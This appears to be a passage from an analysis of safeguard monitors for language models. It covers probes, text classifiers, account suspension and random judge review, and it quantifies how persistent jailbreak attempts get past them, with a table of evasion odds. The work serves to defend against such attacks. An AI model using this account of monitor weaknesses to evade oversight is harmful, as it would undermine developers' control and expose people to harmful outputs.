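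Anthropic's probe and text classifier make somewhat different errors on recorded attacks. However, an attacker who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds will get past both, even if such attempts are rare at first. Anthropic's final system combines the two scores, and only one vulnerability was found in it, which is mildly encouraging evidence that the combination works against attackers who adapt.

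Retraining closes gaps that the developer knows about. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data of their attention probe, it caught nearly all the long attacks, but its miss rate on disguised requests, which weren't in the training data, fell only from 43% to 36%. The developer therefore has to keep finding new kinds of attack. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human attacks on the system, because a developer that relies only on synthetic tests may fit its monitor too closely to a limited set of cases.

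Probes may also be hard to improve, since extra training data didn't help Anthropic's probe. If the cause is a limit on what a linear probe can represent, each new kind of attack will eventually require a larger probe or a text classifier, and the argument from capacity will get stronger over time.

The Google experiment suggests that the number of attempts matters most, and developers can limit it by acting against accounts. Suppose that each attempt either succeeds or raises a flag, and that the developer suspends an account after a fixed number of flags. The table shows the chance that an attacker gets at least one harmful answer before the suspension.

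| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Suspended at first flag | At third flag | At tenth flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 42% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 21% | 21% | 51% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Suspending accounts works well when the monitor rarely misses an attempt, but does little when it misses 42% of them. An attacker can also open a new account, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get one.

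Fast suspensions also harm innocent users. If a system wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless exchanges and the errors are independent, 39% of users would be flagged at least once in 1,000 exchanges, and 1.4% at least three times. The errors won't be independent, though, and a biologist or security researcher could reach three flags in an afternoon. Having a person review the account at the third flag is safer than suspending it automatically.

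Unlike the other measures, random review by a compute-intensive judge doesn't depend on the probe's score, so an attacker gains nothing against it by learning to fool the probe. If the developer reviews the sample afterwards and doesn't block anything immediately, the attacker also gets no feedback and has no reason to resubmit a request in the hope that it won't be sampled the next time.

Random review, however, mostly catches people who get many harmful answers. Suppose a judge as large as the monitored model reads a random 1% of exchanges, which adds about 1% to compute, and misses 21% of the harmful ones it reads. The chance that it flags at least one harmful exchange is 55% for someone who gets 100 harmful answers and 5% for someone who needs only six.
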